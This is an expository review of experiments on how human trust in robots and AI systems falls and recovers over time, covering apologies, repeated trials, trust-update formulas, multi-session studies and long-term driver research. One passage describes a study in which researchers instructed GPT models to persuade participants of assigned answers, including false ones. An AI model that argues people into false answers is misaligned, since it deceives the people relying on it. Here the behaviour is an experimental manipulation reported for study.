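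Compensating people may repair trust better than words alone. In the online experiment reported in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly violated participants' trust and responded with a repair message. Compensation was the most effective repair, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. This makes sense, since compensation gives the person something back, whereas a machine loses nothing by apologizing. However, people may be willing to continue because they expect to be paid for the next mistake, rather than because they trust the robot.

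### Why researchers keep using the design

An experiment in which people sort ten imaginary boxes in a warehouse can test whether an apology itself raises trust, which months of field data often can't. Suppose a company finds that customers whose software apologises trust it more than customers whose software does not. The apology may have worked, or perhaps only the newer version apologises and it also makes fewer errors. In the warehouse experiment, participants are randomly assigned to a repair group, which hears the apology, or a silent group, and everyone sees the same wrong boxes in the same order. If trust then differs by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

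The silent group is as important as random assignment because trust may recover after an error for reasons unrelated to the message. Without that group, a researcher would credit the message with the recovery. The group with the perfect robot is needed to show that the errors reduced trust at all. In the 100-person study, trust fell by about one point more with a silent, erring robot than with a perfect one at each of the three errors.

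In the 2023 online study, Esterwood and Robert ended the session of anyone who failed an attention check and recruited a replacement. They removed 296 people, more than four in ten of those counted, to reach a sample of 400. If one message annoyed or bored people more than another, the remaining groups may no longer have been equivalent, despite random assignment. The results also describe people who pay close attention, which users of a familiar system often don't.

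Single-session experiments provide better evidence that an attempt to repair trust fails than that it has a lasting effect. If an apology barely raises trust a minute later, when it is still fresh and nothing else has happened, a large effect three months later would be surprising. The exception is a promise that the machine goes on to keep, because later good performance could make the promise more convincing than it was at first. A strong effect after one minute, however, is only weak evidence of an effect in the third month.

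### Whether the repair lasts

Most of the highly cited studies that Benk, Kerstan and colleagues examined measured trust only once, so they could not detect a change even within a session. Repair experiments often measure it more than once, with three ratings per mission in the Kox study and six ratings in the warehouse study, but these ratings still cover only a single session. The sixth warehouse rating came right after the third error, and no one asked participants a week later whether they would work with the robot again.

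A single session limits the content of a repair as well as its duration. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) review research from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by AI systems and call for more attention to long-term outcomes. They break an apology into twelve components. Some, such as saying sorry, accepting blame or expressing regret, take a few words. Others commit the speaker to change or to make up for the harm, and one, called demonstration, is carrying out those commitments. The warehouse robot's apology has perhaps two or three of the twelve. A researcher could easily add more words, but adding demonstration would require giving the robot time to behave differently.

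The promise shows the problem best. After box 3, the robot promises to get the next box right, and it does. It then errs at box 6 and repeats the promise. Only one box remains after the third promise, and participants don't rate their trust after that box. The experiment measures how people respond to a promise rather than how they respond to a robot that keeps its promises.

Trust repair may last longer in some tasks than in others, as it did in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a laboratory study with students. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct itself than about its expressions. The paper recommends longer deployments at working sites. Participants felt better about the interaction after the robot's expressions, but these only partly restored belief in its reliability. An apology can therefore improve satisfaction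 more than trust, and a researcher who asked only how pleasant the robot was would overstate the repair.

### Whether the trust was deserved

The warehouse robot is right about seven boxes in ten in both the repair groups and the silent group. If a group that hears an apology trusts the robot more than the silent group does, at least one group has the wrong amount of trust, because both saw the same performance. The trust ratings alone can't show whether the apology corrected an overreaction to a single wrong box or led people to ignore what they saw.

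Esterwood and Robert made their robot 70 per cent reliable because earlier research had found that automation improves performance only when its reliability is above 67 per cent. This choice gives some reason for concern, because the robot is only slightly above that threshold and trust can't rise much before it becomes too high. In their 2023 paper, they warn that if a robot repairs trust effectively but can't perform any better, people will trust it when they should not.

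The game scores participants' approvals and rejections, but Esterwood and Robert used the score mainly to motivate people and analysed the ratings instead. Even a full analysis of the approvals and rejections would probably reveal little about reliance, because participants can compare two serial numbers in a moment and have no reason to take the robot's word. A bookkeeper with 400 invoices has more reason to rely on a machine, because checking them all is tedious.

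The same difficulty is clearer in the Kox study. After the partner said that its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive, students rated its ability higher than they had a few minutes before, although nobody had repaired the sensor. To test whether such a recovery was justified, an experimenter would have to fix the sensor for half the participants, leave it broken for the rest, and continue the mission long enough for them to find out whether their partner's sensor worked.

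## Repeated trials within one session

Repeated-trial studies record a rating or a choice after each of perhaps 15, 20 or 60 tasks, which shows how trust changes during the session. Two people may both rate a robot 5 out of 7 after an hour, though one gave it 5 throughout and the other started at 6, dropped to 3 after an error and then recovered to 5. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, argue that a questionnaire at the end of an experiment gives only a "snapshot view" of trust. They had 32 people take batteries apart with a virtual robot, and found that trust changed more strongly when it was falling than when it was building up.

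Repeated trials also let researchers study how the position of an error in the sequence affects trust. A mistake on the second task may reduce trust by a different amount than the same mistake on the twelfth, after ten good results.

### Early errors, late errors and quick recoveries

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, asked people to estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. The model was accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others, and its explanations were either human-like or not. People trusted the accurate model more. Over the 20 cases, their trust ratings for it rose, but their reliance on its advice held steady. Human-like explanations made no overall difference, but they did raise trust in the accurate model.

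A later experiment, *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), varied when the error came. The 208 participants judged 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing the AI's advice. Trust ratings fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance on the advice fell reliably only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well and then tolerate an occasional error. With ratings alone, the study would not have shown that late errors lowered trust without clearly changing how much people relied on the advice.

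Trust dips similarly in driving simulators. In one setup, an automated car overtook other traffic on a motorway while the driver played a game on a tablet, and the driver rated the car after each manoeuvre. When the car malfunctioned halfway through and pulled over, trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, then returned to roughly its old level after the next faultless overtaking. By the end of the drive, these drivers trusted the car about as much as drivers who had seen no malfunction. Drivers who had learned beforehand why such malfunctions happen, and had practised one, showed no reliable dip. But the malfunction hurt nobody, and each group had only 11 to 16 people, so a modest lasting difference could have gone unnoticed.

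### Several confident mistakes in a row

Recovery was much slower in an experiment by Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the truth. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

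The simulated AI was normally right 70 per cent of the time. Its confidence score was between 45 and 85 per cent when it was right and between 20 and 55 when it was wrong, so people could use the score to tell right answers from wrong ones. For one group, the researchers inserted five wrong answers with scores of 70 per cent or more. The ten questions before and the 45 after followed the normal pattern. This group then bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in a control group that saw no such errors. Right answers with misleadingly low scores also reduced bets, but by less.

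The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. These are the results for the last 20 questions:

| Confident errors | Average bet | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

Bets fell after three confident errors, but a single one had no reliable effect, which fits the quick recoveries in the legal and driving experiments.

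Someone who accepted every answer with a score above 45 per cent and rejected the rest would judge about 91 per cent of the normal questions correctly. By the end, the group with five errors judged 90 per cent correctly, about as good as the scores allowed, yet it still bet 1.5 cents less than the control group. These people had relearned how to tell right answers from wrong ones but had not regained the confidence to act on their judgement. The share of correct judgements is, however, a rougher guide to discrimination than d′. The other groups' judgement recovered less well, and the figures vary erratically from row to row, so a larger study may not find the same result.

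Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bet to measure trust in the AI, but it is a slightly inaccurate measure because participants bet on their own verdict. Someone who was sure the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet therefore indicates uncertainty about whether the AI was right, which is related to distrust but not the same.

Mistrust also spread between topics. When the AI made its confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that topic and 0.5 cents on the other. People's trust therefore had only limited functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense.

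The average session took 6.7 minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the effect long-term because it lasted for dozens of questions. But they note that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between uses might weaken strong trust or mistrust.

### A rule for updating trust

Some researchers have tried to write equations for how trust changes over repeated trials. An early attempt is the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. A fault affected trust over several trials, so an equation that predicts the next rating has to include earlier ratings as well as what the machine has just done.

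Guo and Yang proposed a compact version for robots in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). They treat trust after each task as a probability distribution between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two running totals, α for successes and β for failures:

Expected trust = α ÷ (α + β)

According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The model's typical error (root-mean-square) was 0.072.

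The formula suggests one reason why late errors may do less harm than early ones. Suppose a person's totals are 8 and 2, giving an expected trust of 0.80, and a failure adds 4 to β. Trust drops to 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. For someone with ten times as much experience, the totals are 80 and 20, and the same failure lowers trust only to 80 ÷ 104, or 0.77. If the rule held over months of use, one error would hardly affect a long-time user's trust. But people may forget old successes or give more weight to recent events, in which case an error in the sixth month could lower trust as much as one in the first week.

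An even simpler rule is enough to show why recovery is hard to study in a short session. In this invented example, an error multiplies trust by 0.7, and each success closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap to complete trust:

- After an error: new trust = 0.7 × old trust
- After a success: new trust = old trust + 0.05 × (1 − old trust)

A person's trust that starts at 0.80 drops to 0.56 after an error. It rises to 0.66 after five successes and returns to 0.80 after 16.

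A second hypothetical person never fully regains trust in the machine. This person's trust also drops to 0.56, but each success then closes 22 per cent of the remaining gap to a lower ceiling of 0.70.

| Successes since the error | Full recovery | Partial recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

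Over the first five successes, the two curves differ by at most about one point in a hundred, which is too small a difference for any trust questionnaire to detect. An experiment that ends there can't distinguish people whose trust will recover fully from those whose trust won't. Because both equations fit the five measurements, any prediction beyond them depends on which equation the researchers chose.

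More trials would distinguish these two people only if nothing else changed. After 30 tasks in a row, a real participant may be tired or bored, or may have worked out that the experiment is about errors.

### Conversations with and without feedback

Most of these systems were older AI that gave a sentence length, an answer or a percentage, which the user could accept or reject. Current assistants can argue for their answers, which might help people recognise bad advice or make it more convincing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5 and the since-withdrawn GPT-4.5.

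Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a model acting as an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. The first four conversations gave the model a track record. Depending on the participant's group, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

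The 123 students in the first experiment were told the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second were never told. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to one condition or the other, which removed the worry that the first two groups had differed in some other way. It also included a comparison in which the model gave only an answer, with no conversation. The fourth recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback, and had other participants play the advisor for some of them.

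The last question differed between experiments. In the first two, it was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged about 95 per cent. In the fourth, participants were again confident, but only half of them were right. The table shows how often the advisor persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

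| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

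People relied much more on a model that had been right than on one that had been wrong when they got feedback, but the model's record made no reliable difference when they got none. The gap between 48 and 38 per cent in the third experiment is small enough to be chance, so it shows only that people failed to rely less on a bad advisor, not that they preferred one.

Jones and colleagues describe the 67 and 21 per cent as evidence that people learn to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones. That is true, but the model was always wrong in those final conversations. It persuaded two-thirds of the people who had seen it get four answers right to abandon a correct answer. It is reasonable to give weight to an advisor with a perfect record, and these people had calibrated their trust to the model's past performance. But feedback on the first four answers only taught them how much to trust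 the model in general, and did not teach them to recognise the fifth answer as false.

Feedback did not stop people from following a bad model when they were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of unsure participants sided with a model that had been wrong all four times, even though they had been told about each error. The researchers estimated that people with so little confidence would have switched about 40 per cent of the time by chance, so the model's advice still persuaded some of them. Yet these participants distrusted the model, rating their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

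The second experiment shows a similar split without feedback. Participants estimated that the consistently wrong model had made more errors than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often at the end. During the first four conversations, when they disagreed with the model, they sided with it 53 per cent of the time if it was always wrong and 83 per cent if it was always right. In the terms used here, they showed some discrimination between true and false claims, but it did not lead them to calibrate their later reliance. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

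Participants also struggled to explain the errors. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong model thought it about equally likely that the model was mistaken and that someone had instructed it to mislead them, although the second was true. In Kox's experiment, the soldiers' partner lost more perceived benevolence after choosing to take a risk than after a sensor fault, but it announced its reasons, which an AI assistant that misleads people will not usually do.

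### Trust that starts high

Reliance on the model was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while human advisors persuaded 50 per cent. After a perfect record, the AI's share had risen only to 90 per cent by the fifth conversation, and the increase could be due to chance.

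Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The evidence that trust starts high is stronger than the evidence that it is not gained. The AI argued for a true answer in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones, which made the last ones harder to win. When the researchers compared conversations in which the AI argued for true and false answers equally often, a perfect record raised its success rate from 74 to 90 per cent. They had not planned this comparison, and another way of making it gave a weaker result. People may therefore gain some trust from good experience, but they have little room to do so when they begin by agreeing with the machine most of the time.

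If trust starts too high, researchers who begin with an error and measure the recovery may count a return to that inflated level as a success. Likewise, a flat curve can mean either that a user's trust was right from the beginning or that nothing has happened to correct it.

The experiment was artificial in several ways. Few real assistants are wrong every time, and the researchers had told this one to persuade people of its assigned answer, whether or not it was true. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, so they may have tried less hard than someone with money or health at stake. Their feedback was either immediate and authoritative or absent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that five short conversations in one session are a small sample of a relationship that may include hundreds of them over several years.

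### Which errors people notice

The update rule above assumes that the user knows whether each result was a success. Suppose a system makes one error in every 20 tasks. Under that rule, the trust of a user who notices every error will move between 0.59 just after an error and 0.85 just before the next, always below the system's accuracy of 95 per cent. A user who notices no errors will count all 20 tasks as successes and drift toward complete trust. This user's trust would follow the same curve if the system were wrong half the time, and more trials would only make the user more certain.

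Feedback may explain why some repeated-trial studies find learning and others do not. Dhuliawala's participants saw the outcome after every bet, and a failure is obvious when a car pulls over on the motorway. The people who judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions never found out the correct diagnoses, and their calibration showed no sign of improving.

Jones and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people learned to tell good human advisors from bad ones without being told the right answers. In one, the advisors estimated the dates of historical events. Anyone with a rough idea of the period would notice the error if an advisor dated the American constitution to 1450. People can use their own knowledge to spot such errors, but they tend to ask an AI about things they don't know. A fluent explanation may also make a poor answer harder to recognise than a wild guess at a date.

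Repeated use helps people calibrate their trust in a machine only to the extent that they see its errors, either because someone reveals the right answer or because they know enough to spot the mistake. A bookkeeper can check the machine's entries against her invoices, but once she stops checking, she counts each wrong entry as another success, at least until a supplier complains about a payment she approved six weeks earlier.

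## Experiments that bring people back over days and weeks

In multi-session experiments, a person can forget a machine's error between sessions, brood over it, or hear from a colleague that it happens all the time. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) offers one theory of what such experiments should find. It proposes that people and robots who work together build up "relationship equity", an emotional resource that predicts how much goodwill exists between them.

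If goodwill protects trust in a robot, the same error should do less damage in the sixth week than on the first day, and an apology should work better on someone who has had weeks of good service. A single-session study can't test either prediction because it ends before much goodwill can form. The theory covers both repair, which raises trust that is too low, and what de Visser and colleagues call "dampening", which lowers trust that is too high.

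A late error might do less harm because people have built up goodwill toward the machine, or because a long record outweighs one failure, as Guo and Yang's running totals of successes and failures predict. If goodwill matters, a friendly assistant should lose less trust after an error than a curt one with the same record, whereas the running totals predict the same loss for both. Testing this would take two versions of an assistant and several weeks. Experimenters have mostly varied when the errors come, which can show whether late errors do less harm but not why.

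### Errors on the first visit or the last

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Evaluating people’s perceptions of trust in a robot*, invited six people to a furnished house twice a week for three weeks. A robot there served drinks, played games and booked restaurants. It also told a visitor something private about the participant, and seemed to have left the gas on. These two serious errors happened on the first day for three participants and on the last day for the other three. At the end of the last visit, an alarm sounded, and the robot announced a (simulated) fire in the garage and asked who should deal with it.

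Of the three people who had just seen the errors, two left the fire to the robot and one chose to fight it with the robot. None of the three who had seen the errors at the start wanted the robot involved, even though it had made no errors in the five visits since. The goodwill theory would predict this, but if the timing made no difference, a split this clean among six people would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

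On the questionnaire, however, people who trusted the robot with the fire rated its reliability lower (4.17 out of 7) than those who preferred to call the fire brigade (6.17). People may have based their ratings on the robot's most recent performance and their choice on something earlier. Rossi and colleagues also object that de Visser's model assumes the person wants the relationship to succeed, which may no longer be true after a deep loss of trust.

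Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, tested the effect of error order on 201 people, who searched a mock housing site in three online sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches, each for the one home out of 12 that met a fictional tenant's requirements. People could open the listings themselves or ask an AI system for a suggestion, and they earned 25 pence for each right answer. The system was either right on both searches in a session or wrong on both, which gave eight possible orders over the three sessions, with about 25 people in each.

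Trust fell reliably when a bad session followed a good one, but it could recover. Among people who had one bad session and then two good ones, trust in the system rose after each good session.

People with only one good session reported more trust on average if it came first than if it came last, and Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude from this that first impressions matter. Averaging the ratings favours that result, because if a good session lifts trust for several days, it can raise all three ratings when it comes first but only one when it comes last. Among people with two good sessions, the order made no reliable difference.

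People's behavior in the last session depended less on what had happened before. The table shows, for the first and second searches, how often people who opened the system's suggestion in session 3 then submitted it.

| Advice in sessions 1 and 2 | Accepted right advice in session 3 | Accepted wrong advice in session 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 84% and 89% | 11% and 11% |
| Right, wrong | 71% and 93% | 7% and 21% |
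| Wrong, right | 53% and 72% | 6% and 6% |
| Wrong, wrong | 67% and 73% | 13% and 14% |

Even after two bad sessions, people accepted most of the right suggestions and few of the wrong ones, because they could compare a suggested home with the requirements before submitting it. However, each of these acceptance rates is based on only 7 to 19 people and leaves out anyone who had stopped asking for help. When the system was wrong every time, the share of people who opened its suggestion fell from 54 per cent in the first search to 29 per cent in the last.

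A good first session may have made people careless for a while. In session 2, people whose first session had been good accepted 30 to 44 per cent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 0 to 20 per cent among those whose first session had been bad. The effect had gone by session 3, even among people whose first two sessions had both been good.

### Tolerance, and trust that no longer predicts reliance

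Kahr's legal-advice experiments each took one session, but in a later one, people planned deliveries with AI advice in four sessions over two weeks. The researchers varied how well the AI performed, how they presented it and how uncertain the task was. Kahr describes the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025).

Across the thesis's studies, Kahr found that first experiences could anchor people's behaviour, leading them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time. As they became familiar with it, they grew more tolerant of its errors. That tolerance fits de Visser's theory, but Kahr warns that it may not always be appropriate. People who keep trusting a good system after one bad day will also be slower to stop relying on a system that is getting worse.

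Kahr also found that trust and reliance changed differently over time. In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 103 people used an image classifier with explanations for three days, and the statistical link from trust to reliance weakened over that time. People may form habits or learn which cases to check. Either would make trust ratings less useful for predicting what they do next.

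### Cruise control that failed every day

Tolmeijer's participants could stop asking a bad system for help, but Kazi and colleagues had their 15 drivers keep the cruise control on, even in the group whose system failed on all ten days. Each day's test drive lasted five minutes. In the faulty version, the car suddenly accelerated once it passed 50 miles an hour. After driving, participants drew a diagram of how the system worked, wrote a diary entry and rated their trust on ten items, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely high").

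For the first four days, typical trust scores in all three groups were around 3, or "moderate". Trust then rose in the group whose cruise control always worked, before levelling off from day 7. It stayed at moderate throughout in the group whose system always failed. In the group whose system failed on half the days, it ranged between "quite low" and slightly above moderate. A one-day study would have found little difference in trust between the first two groups.

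The drivers' moderate trust is surprising, given that the car lunged forward on every trip. Kazi and colleagues attribute it to automation bias, a tendency to trust machines too readily, but the questionnaire may have contributed. The researchers' average included ratings of the system's predictability and of the driver's confidence in their own rating. Drivers could score both items high without trusting the car, because a fault that always occurs at the same speed is quite predictable and a driver can be very confident that a system is bad. But a driver who chose 5 for those two items and 1 for the other eight would average only 1.8, so this cannot fully explain scores of 3. The drivers may also have cared less about the fault because nobody gets hurt in a simulator. They first rated their trust after the first test drive, so the study would have missed any drop in trust during that drive.

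The comparison between groups is weak evidence. The study had only 15 drivers in three groups, presumably five in each. The researchers compared the groups on each of the ten days and found a statistically significant difference only on day 7, between the system that always worked and the one that always failed. Ten such tests could produce at least one significant result by chance up to 40 per cent of the time. With so few drivers, the study could also have missed large real differences. The rise in trust among drivers of the reliable system is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing the same people over time.

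Drivers whose system always failed said in their diaries and interviews that they were very disappointed with it, but their trust scores stayed moderate. A user can therefore be dissatisfied with a system and still report more trust in it than its performance justifies.

Ten days of practice also did not give drivers an accurate mental model of the system. A third of their diagrams included an anti-crash system, although the manual said explicitly that the car did not have one. Drivers explained that the car had slowed down when they came up behind another one. When they crashed, some wrote that the anti-crash function was malfunctioning. In the group with the reliable system, the diagrams stopped changing at about day 4 while trust was still rising, so those drivers came to trust the system more without correcting their idea of what it was for.

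### Honest and idealised descriptions

Kazi's drivers all read the same manual, but Beggiato and Krems varied the description in an experiment published in 2013. Beggiato also reports it in a doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. They divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17. One group read an accurate account of adaptive cruise control, including the situations it could not handle. Another read an idealised account that left these problems out. The third read an overcritical account that warned of extra problems that never occurred.

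Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway with the same system three times within six weeks. The researchers measured how often drivers completed a visual task while driving, since a driver who expects trouble should neglect the task and watch the road.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Rose steadily | Drivers neglected the side task before real problems arose |
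| Idealised | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers did so only after meeting a problem once |
| Overcritical | Started lower, then rose steadily | Watchfulness for the invented problems faded by the second drive |

Drivers who knew about the failures in advance did not lose trust when the failures occurred, which fits the single-session malfunction experiment on a simulated motorway. Too many warnings also did little harm here, lowering trust only at the beginning. An honest description therefore seems better for a company that wants its customers' trust to last, although a study of only the first drive might have favoured the idealised one.

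Once drivers who read the idealised description had met a problem, they watched the road more closely in similar situations on later drives. Their behaviour became better suited to the system even as their trust fell, and their mental model moved toward that of the drivers who read the accurate description. The system's performance alone can't easily explain their low trust, because the drivers with the accurate description experienced the same performance and trusted it more and more. Those given the idealised description may have felt misled, which Mayer and colleagues would treat as a question of integrity rather than ability. Three drives may also be too few to show a later recovery.

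As drivers gained experience, problems they had read about but never encountered also tended to drop out of their mental models. These problems were invented for the simulator, so forgetting them did no harm. But Beggiato found the same effect in a companion study on real roads, where drivers had read about real limits in the owner's manual. In the thesis, Beggiato recommends that cars remind drivers of such limits from time to time.

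In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations*, 53 people searched images with the help of AI recommendations over several weeks. Some of the feedback came late, which is closer to the bookkeeper's situation than to that of a driver, who learns of a failure immediately. The study modeled changes in reported trust using ten predictors, many of them based on this delayed feedback.

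### An explanation after the error

Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, tracked trust for days after a system explained its mistake. On each of seven working days, 171 people studied a text about new technology and took a short quiz on it. A system called PLANT recommended which passages to learn, although the researchers had prepared its recommendations themselves.

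On day 4, 82 people received a faulty recommendation. Of these, 46 received a notice that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now solved. They could look up which passages the model had wrongly picked. The other 36 received no notice. PLANT made no further errors, so the assurance proved true. The table shows the average trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

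| Group | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error, with explanations | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No error, without explanations | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Error on day 4, explained | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Error on day 4, not explained | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

Trust fell by about ten points despite three days of good service. By the next day, the group that got an explanation had regained all of the lost trust, while the other group had regained less than half. Zafari and colleagues still count their hypothesis as unsupported, because neither the difference between the groups on day 5 (p = .19) nor the difference in their average trust across days 4 and 5 was statistically significant.

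That verdict seems too strict. They predicted that trust would increase more in the group with the explanation, and it did, rising 11.4 points compared with 3.9. This difference in gains was statistically significant in their own test (p < .05). The result is still fragile, partly because the group with the explanation started from a slightly lower point on day 4. Since the first day, this group had also had access to a general description of how PLANT worked, so the notice may not account for the whole difference.

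It is less clear which group ended up better calibrated. For one item on the trust scale, participants estimate what percentage of the time PLANT performed as instructed. By day 5, four of its five recommendations (80 per cent) had been good, which almost exactly matches the average rating from the group without the notice. The match may be a coincidence, because the scale averages a dozen items and people who had seen no errors rated PLANT below 90. The group with the notice also had a good reason to expect more than 80 per cent, because they knew someone had fixed the fault.

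No multi-session experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to receive an apology, a denial or a promise and then measured their trust days later. So it is unknown whether an apology such as "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" still affects trust a week later.

### Paying people to return

Zafari and colleagues first tried one session a week for seven weeks. Of the 75 participants in this pilot, 13 completed it. They then shortened the study to seven days and replaced a prize draw with a payment of 35 euros, plus 50 cents for every correct quiz answer.

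Tolmeijer and colleagues kept 203 of their 255 participants through three sessions in under a week, paying a bonus of one pound for each return. Their eight groups finished at nearly equal sizes, which suggests that bad advice did not drive many people out of the study. It might well have done so without the bonus, and customers are not usually paid to return to an assistant that has given them bad advice.

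## Long-term studies of drivers and pilots

Car owners and air force pilots keep using a machine for months without a researcher paying them to come back, and its mistakes can injure them. Researchers can therefore study their trust over long periods and under real risk. However, researchers don't control when the machine fails, and most users experience very few failures.

### Ten drives on the same road

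*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) reports the road study that accompanied Beggiato's simulator experiment. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove a test car along the same route ten times within two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance of the system (roughly, how useful and pleasant they found it) all followed the power law of learning. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, by which point the drivers had covered 185 kilometres in about three and a half hours.

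A power law describes progress that is fast at first and then slows down. For a trust rating that rises toward a ceiling, one version is:

Trust after drive n = ceiling − gap × n^(−k)

The gap is how far trust is below its ceiling after the first drive, and k sets how quickly trust approaches the ceiling. With invented values of 6 for the ceiling, 2 for the gap and 1 for k, trust is 4.0 after the first drive, 5.0 after the second, 5.5 after the fourth and 5.75 after the eighth. The remaining distance to the ceiling halves each time the number of drives doubles. Trust rises by 1.6 points between the first and fifth drives but only 0.2 between the fifth and tenth, and the smaller rise would be hard to detect among 15 people.

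Drivers seem to follow this curve only if they know the system's limits in advance. In *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato includes this condition because trust fell among the simulator drivers who had read an idealised description of the system.

Trust and acceptance did not decline up to the tenth drive, even though the drivers tended to forget the limits they had read about but never met. The car's limits had not changed, so the drivers were just as comfortable with it while knowing fewer reasons to be careful. A researcher who looked only at their trust ratings would have concluded that nothing had changed since the fifth drive.

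The forgetting may have done no harm on that road. If a limit never appears on a route in ten drives, a driver's trust can suit that route quite well, but it becomes a problem when the driver takes the car somewhere else. It's also unclear whether smooth driving caused the forgetting, since people forget manuals anyway. A group who read the manual but didn't drive would have helped to separate the two explanations.

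Ten drives also give people little chance to encounter one of the system's rare limits. If a problem occurs on one drive in 50, about 82 per cent of drivers won't see it in ten drives, but someone who drives 250 times in six months almost certainly will.

### Six months of ownership

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed drivers in their own cars for six months. They recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and analysed 37 of them. The drivers took the same true-or-false test six times and rated their confidence in their answers. Eight questions covered what the system does, and 15 covered what it can't do, such as react to a traffic cone in the road.

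| Average score | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | 89.5% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| What it cannot do | 57.5% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

Drivers' confidence clearly rose (p < .001). Their overall test score rose from 68.6 to 74.9 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance (p = .08). After six months of driving, they answered about one more question out of 15 correctly on the system's limits, and nearly all of that gain came in the first eight weeks. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2022), which published the study, states without qualification in a fact sheet that understanding improved, a stronger claim than the result supports.

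The confidence figures can't be compared directly with the test scores. Drivers rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and the researchers divided the average by 4, so someone with no confidence would still score 25 per cent. The figures can show that confidence rose, but not that it exceeded knowledge by nine points.

The drivers also differed widely, which the averages do not show. Carney and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their knowledge and confidence at the end of the study. Working back from the reported changes gives each group's starting scores.

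| Group at week 24 | Drivers | Knowledge, week 1 to week 24 | Confidence, week 1 to week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High knowledge, high confidence | 10 | 75.3% to 90.5% | 74.4% to 93.6% |
| High knowledge, lower confidence | 8 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 72.2% to 75.0% |
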